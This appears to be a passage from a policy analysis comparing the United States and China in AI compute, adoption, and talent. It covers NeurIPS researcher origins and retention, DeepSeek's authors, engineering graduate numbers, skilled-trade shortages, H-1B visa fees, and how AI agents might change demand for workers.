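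Even free models need chips to run. Kahl argues in Foreign Affairs that America's lead in compute lets its companies afford to serve huge numbers of customers, which Chinese competitors cannot easily match. The United States has about seven times China's compute and a quarter of its population, so it has nearly 30 times as much compute per person, though American data centres also serve foreign customers. If AI agents come to do a large share of all work, China could have the models and the factories but too little computing power to run agents in every factory.

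Adoption in the United States sped up in the months when Fable 5 and Kimi K3 were released, which suggests that better models help AI spread. But closed and open-weight models improved at the same time, so the Census figures cannot show which kind contributed to faster adoption.

When factory managers reported their obstacles to adopting AI in 2021, about 43% named cost, 28% the difficulty of finding a use for it and 12% a lack of expertise. Cheap open-weight models help most with cost. More capable models help with expertise and should also create new uses, because a model that can plan maintenance or redesign a process is useful to factories that had no need for machine vision. If a future model could reorganise a plant in weeks without the early losses, a few months of exclusive access would be worth much more to American manufacturers than it is today, provided they had enough plants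 to reorganise.

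## Talent data: who builds AI and who can put it to use

A factory that adopts AI needs engineers to connect it to the machines and electricians to keep the machines running. Hardly any of them could train a frontier model. People who compare countries' "AI talent" often group these workers with the researchers who build such models, though each group matters at a different stage of turning a good model into national power.

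| Group | What they do | What a shortage would weaken |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier researchers | Invent methods and train the best models | The lead in models, and how long it lasts |
| Engineers who apply AI | Fit models into companies, weapons and public services | The step from models to output and military strength |
| Skilled industrial workers | Build and maintain factories, power plants and data centres | The same step, and the supply of compute |

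Researchers sign papers, so outsiders can trace their careers. Nobody has comparably good data on the engineers or the electricians.

### Where leading researchers train and work

Most of the studies follow people who publish at NeurIPS, the largest AI conference. *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (Damien Ma and Binyi Yang, Carnegie Endowment, September 2026) traces more than 10,000 of the 25,677 authors at the 2025 conference from first degree to current employer, and defines a researcher's origin as the country of that first degree. *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026) explains that researchers enter these career histories themselves on OpenReview, the site that handles the conference's submissions.

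| NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work in the United States | 59% | 46% | 34% |
| Work in China | 11% | 27% | 41% |
| Took their first degree in China | 29% | 46% | 57% |
| Chinese-origin researchers who work in China | 37% | 57% | 69% |

The 2019 column comes from *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025), which uses an earlier edition of the same project with a sample of only 675.

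China has kept many more of its own graduates but attracted very few of anyone else's. By Ma and Yang's figures, the share of all the researchers who both took a first degree in China and work there is

0.57 × 0.69 ≈ 39%.

Of the leading researchers, 41% work in China, and only about one in 25 of those took their first degree elsewhere. The United States, by contrast, produced 13% of the researchers and kept 89% of those, or about 12% of the total. Yet 34% work there, so roughly two-thirds of America's leading researchers took their first degree abroad. The Economist analysed 600 papers from the same conference in March 2026 and found that as many authors at American institutions had a Chinese first degree as an American one, about 35% each.

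Ma and Yang also report that 30 Chinese-origin researchers work in the United States for every American-origin researcher in China, down from 46 in 2022. This ratio doesn't count Chinese researchers who have returned from the United States.

### What publications miss

China employs somewhat more NeurIPS authors than the United States, but American companies still build the best models, so employing the most authors is evidently not enough to lead. One reason may be compute. The United States has about seven times as much compute as China, and more than eight times as much per author.

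The counts also favour China in some ways. The Economist points out that Chinese scientists often need papers at top conferences to win promotion, while many of the best American researchers work in laboratories that keep their methods secret. Google was the leading institution in 2022 and Peking University in 2025, which could mean that companies were publishing less or that Peking University improved. Data on people inside the secretive laboratories are fragmentary. The Economist found that 15% of 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 had a degree from a Chinese university, but its list included marketing and design staff.

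The "elite" category has also become broader, as NeurIPS accepted 5,823 papers in 2025, up from 1,428 in 2019. America's share of authors fell by about two-fifths, but its number of authors more than doubled if the total grew at the same rate as papers. In 2022, far more of roughly the top 2% of researchers still worked in the United States than in any other country, according to MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*. Whether that lead has lasted matters more to a race for the best model than where the typical conference author works.

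### Staying, leaving and not arriving

Of the 100 Chinese-origin researchers in the 2019 sample who worked at American institutions, Sheehan and Zhuang found that 87 were still at American institutions six years later, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. That is close to the older pattern CSET found, in which nine out of ten Chinese citizens who finished AI doctorates in America stayed for at least five years. There has been no mass return of established researchers, despite years of visa delays and espionage cases, many of which collapsed.

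But a few departures can matter a lot. One of the ten was Yang Zhilin, who earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and went home to found Moonshot, the company that developed Kimi K3.

The larger change is among people who never come. Fortune (2026) reports from Stanford's AI Index that the number of AI scholars moving to the United States has fallen 89% since 2017, including 80% in the past year alone. Together those figures mean that arrivals a year earlier were still

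0.11 / 0.20 = 55%

of their 2017 level, so about half of the fall happened in a single year. Part of so sudden a drop could be moves that have yet to appear in the records. More scholars still enter than leave. But since two-thirds of the leading researchers in America started abroad, a few years of such low arrivals would do more damage than the departures have.

### DeepSeek's authors

DeepSeek is the best-known test of whether a Chinese company needs people with American training. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, examined the 223 researchers credited on the company's first five main papers. Their June 2026 update for the Hoover Institution covers 356 researchers and seven papers, up to the one on DeepSeek V4. Of the 271 researchers whose affiliations they could establish, 145 (53.5%) had spent their whole recorded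 careers at Chinese institutions.

The share of authors who had always been in China is uncertain because 85 authors have no known affiliations. It would be 41% if none of those 85 had always been in China and 65% if all had. The higher figure is probably closer to the truth, because people with no publication history tend to be young and DeepSeek recruits heavily from Chinese universities. But someone who took a master's degree abroad and published nothing there could look as if they had never left.

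Of the 356 DeepSeek authors, 80 had worked or studied at an American institution. They were the most cited group, with an average of 4,108 citations, and most of them are now in China. In the 2025 study, 63% of the authors with American ties had spent only one year in the United States, so many of these ties were slight. Still, Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* goes further than this evidence allows when it describes DeepSeek's team as entirely educated in China. That may be right about the core contributors to its R1 model, none of whom had a foreign degree, according to The Economist.

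A mostly home-grown workforce has been enough to build models several months behind the frontier. It might also be enough to lead, but DeepSeek's chip shortage makes it impossible to tell.

### Counting engineers

China awarded about 1.7 million bachelor's degrees in science and engineering in 2020, and the United States about 500,000. The figures appear in 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), a Chinese account of a *Washington Post* article by Ma. China has more than four times as many people, so the United States awarded about a quarter more of these degrees per person. Total numbers still matter for how many factories a country can modernise at once.

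National comparisons of technical talent have a poor record. In the mid-2000s, American politicians often repeated that China produced 600,000 engineers a year and America 70,000. Gary Gereffi and Vivek Wadhwa at Duke University showed in 2005 that the Chinese total included two- and three-year diplomas. When they counted only bachelor's degrees, and included computing in both countries, they got about 352,000 for China and 137,000 for America, which reduced the ratio from almost nine to one to less than three to one.

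The graduates also differ in skill. Prashant Loyalka and colleagues gave the same exam to final-year computer science students in several countries and reported in 2019 that Americans scored about 0.8 standard deviations above Chinese students. If scores follow a bell curve, only about 21% of the Chinese students would reach the American average. If the same gap held for all science and engineering graduates, which is a very rough assumption, China would produce 360,000 a year at or above the American average and the United States 250,000. That would reduce China's lead from 3.4 times the American number to 1.4 times. The test is several years old, and Chinese universities have improved since.

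China is training people to apply AI. It added more than 2,000 undergraduate AI programmes after 2018, according to WRAL TechWire's *In One Key Artificial Intelligence Metric, China Pulls Ahead of the U.S*, and Ma said at the time that many focused on industry and manufacturing. Ding calls such training skill infrastructure, though a degree with "AI" in its name does not guarantee a competent engineer. Times Higher Education's *DeepSeek harnesses links with Chinese universities in talent war* reports that many Chinese graduates also struggle to find work, and that the government wants universities to match their courses more closely to industry's needs.

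In the United States, technology companies attract AI specialists away from industries that might apply AI. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) compares job moves by AI workers with those of other workers in 2022. AI workers from every sector were more likely than their non-AI colleagues to move to technology firms. The study does not cover China, so it can't show whether Chinese manufacturers keep their specialists any better.

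### Electricians and machinists

The United States and China both have forecasts of large shortages in skilled trades, but the figures are not directly comparable. The consultancy Deloitte and the Manufacturing Institute, an American industry body, warned in 2024 that 1.9 million US manufacturing jobs could go unfilled by 2033. Chinese ministries forecast in 2017 that ten priority industries would be short of nearly 30 million people by 2025, including 4.5 million in machine tools and robotics. The Chinese figure includes engineers as well as workers. Both figures are projections of future demand, not counts of vacancies, and both come from organisations that wanted more support for training.

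Whether employers face a shortage also depends on what they pay. An employer who cannot find a machinist at $25 an hour may find one at $40. Comparing wage growth in the skilled trades with wage growth in other jobs would give better evidence of a shortage than a survey of employers' complaints.

The evidence is clearer that America trains these workers haphazardly. Uday et al. (2025) say that community colleges and technical institutes are chronically short of money, and that students find the many certificates confusing because no common standard connects them. China's problem is partly the reverse, since it has many graduates whom its factories don't want.

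### Visas and research money

In August 2026 the Trump administration proposed a fee on H-1B visas, which let American companies hire skilled foreigners. DHS's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) would charge employers $103,265 for each application that counts towards the annual limit. The United States awards 85,000 of them a year, and the administration says companies have used them to replace Americans, according to Gulf News' *Trump govt proposes $103k fee for skilled worker visa*. Two months earlier a federal judge had ruled a similar charge unlawful (Stan, 2026, *Trump wants a $103,265 fee on new H-1B visas*).

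The fee would hurt frontier laboratories least. Spread over the usual three years of a first visa, it comes to about $34,000 a year, which adds 3% to the cost of a researcher who earns $1 million and 34% to the cost of an engineer who earns $100,000. Universities would not pay it because they are exempt from the annual limit. A medium-sized manufacturer that wanted one foreign engineer to install its AI would pay the full fee, although the administration's AI plan identifies slow adoption as the bottleneck.

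Chinese students face separate obstacles. A 2020 order by President Trump, still in force, bars some Chinese graduate students and researchers, and Ma wants the government to revoke it. The Economist reports that Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked about researchers' ties to China. Simon (2026) argues that such restrictions weaken America more than they harm China, because the United States has been so good at attracting and keeping able Chinese students. The retention figures support this for AI, but they don't measure how much sensitive knowledge left with those who went home. Preventing that loss is the main justification for the restrictions.

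The administration also asked Congress for significant cuts to science agencies in 2027. Long (2026) objects in *Don’t Push STEM Talent Out* that many people with science doctorates take jobs that depend on this money. America still spent about $1 trillion on research and development in 2024, and companies did most of that spending, according to Agarwal in *America’s STEM Talent Pipelines Are Under Strain*. But companies train few doctoral students. Cobb (2026) reports in *NSB Report on U.S. Science and Engineering Released Amid Dismissals* that China's research and development spending passed America's for the first time in 2024.

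Beijing has introduced a visa for scientists and generous grants, but has had trouble recruiting foreigners, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). It has done better with its own citizens. One scheme, the Qiming Plan, offers returning researchers more than 700,000 yuan (about $100,000) a year, plus research grants and help with housing. Among Chinese NeurIPS authors with foreign graduate degrees, the share who had returned rose from 12% in 2019 to 28% in 2025. Nobody has separated the effect of these offers from the effects of China's booming AI industry or a less welcoming America. Recent returnees interviewed by The Economist mentioned jobs, interesting work and family.

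### If AI can do the work

The supply of talent would matter less if AI replaced these workers. The engineers who apply AI are the most exposed, because most of their work is writing software, connecting systems and reading documentation, and agents already do much of that. Agents also do a growing share of frontier research, but someone still has to choose which experiments to run with scarce compute. Laboratories are competing fiercely for people who do this well, which suggests they expect to need them for at least a few more years. AI would probably replace electricians and machinists last, since that takes dexterous robots as well as good models.

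In that order, the first effects would favour the United States. A country's supply of engineers would come to depend more on its chips than on its universities. If both countries devoted the same share of their compute to engineering agents, the United States would have about seven times as many agents as China, which would more than offset China's advantage in graduates. Automated research would also make the United States less dependent on Chinese students. China could narrow the gap by using more efficient models or, if Washington allowed it, by renting American ones.

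If AI could do the engineering, the shortage would be of people who work with their hands. Suppose engineers take a year to design a factory and tradespeople take two years to build it. Instant design would cut the total from three years to two, but even better AI engineering wouldn't reduce it further. AI could also guide inexperienced workers through difficult jobs, but it could do that in China too. Robots would eventually remove the constraint, and China makes and installs far more of them.

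The timing also affects which policies are worth pursuing. A doctorate takes five or six years and an electrician's apprenticeship four or five, so students who start now will have little influence on who builds AGI if it arrives before 2030. Visas can bring in trained researchers within months, so restricting them makes little sense for a government that believes the race is close. Training electricians is a safer long-term investment than training researchers or programmers, because America will need electricians to build power plants and factories if AI progress stalls, and even more of them if AI makes design work almost free.
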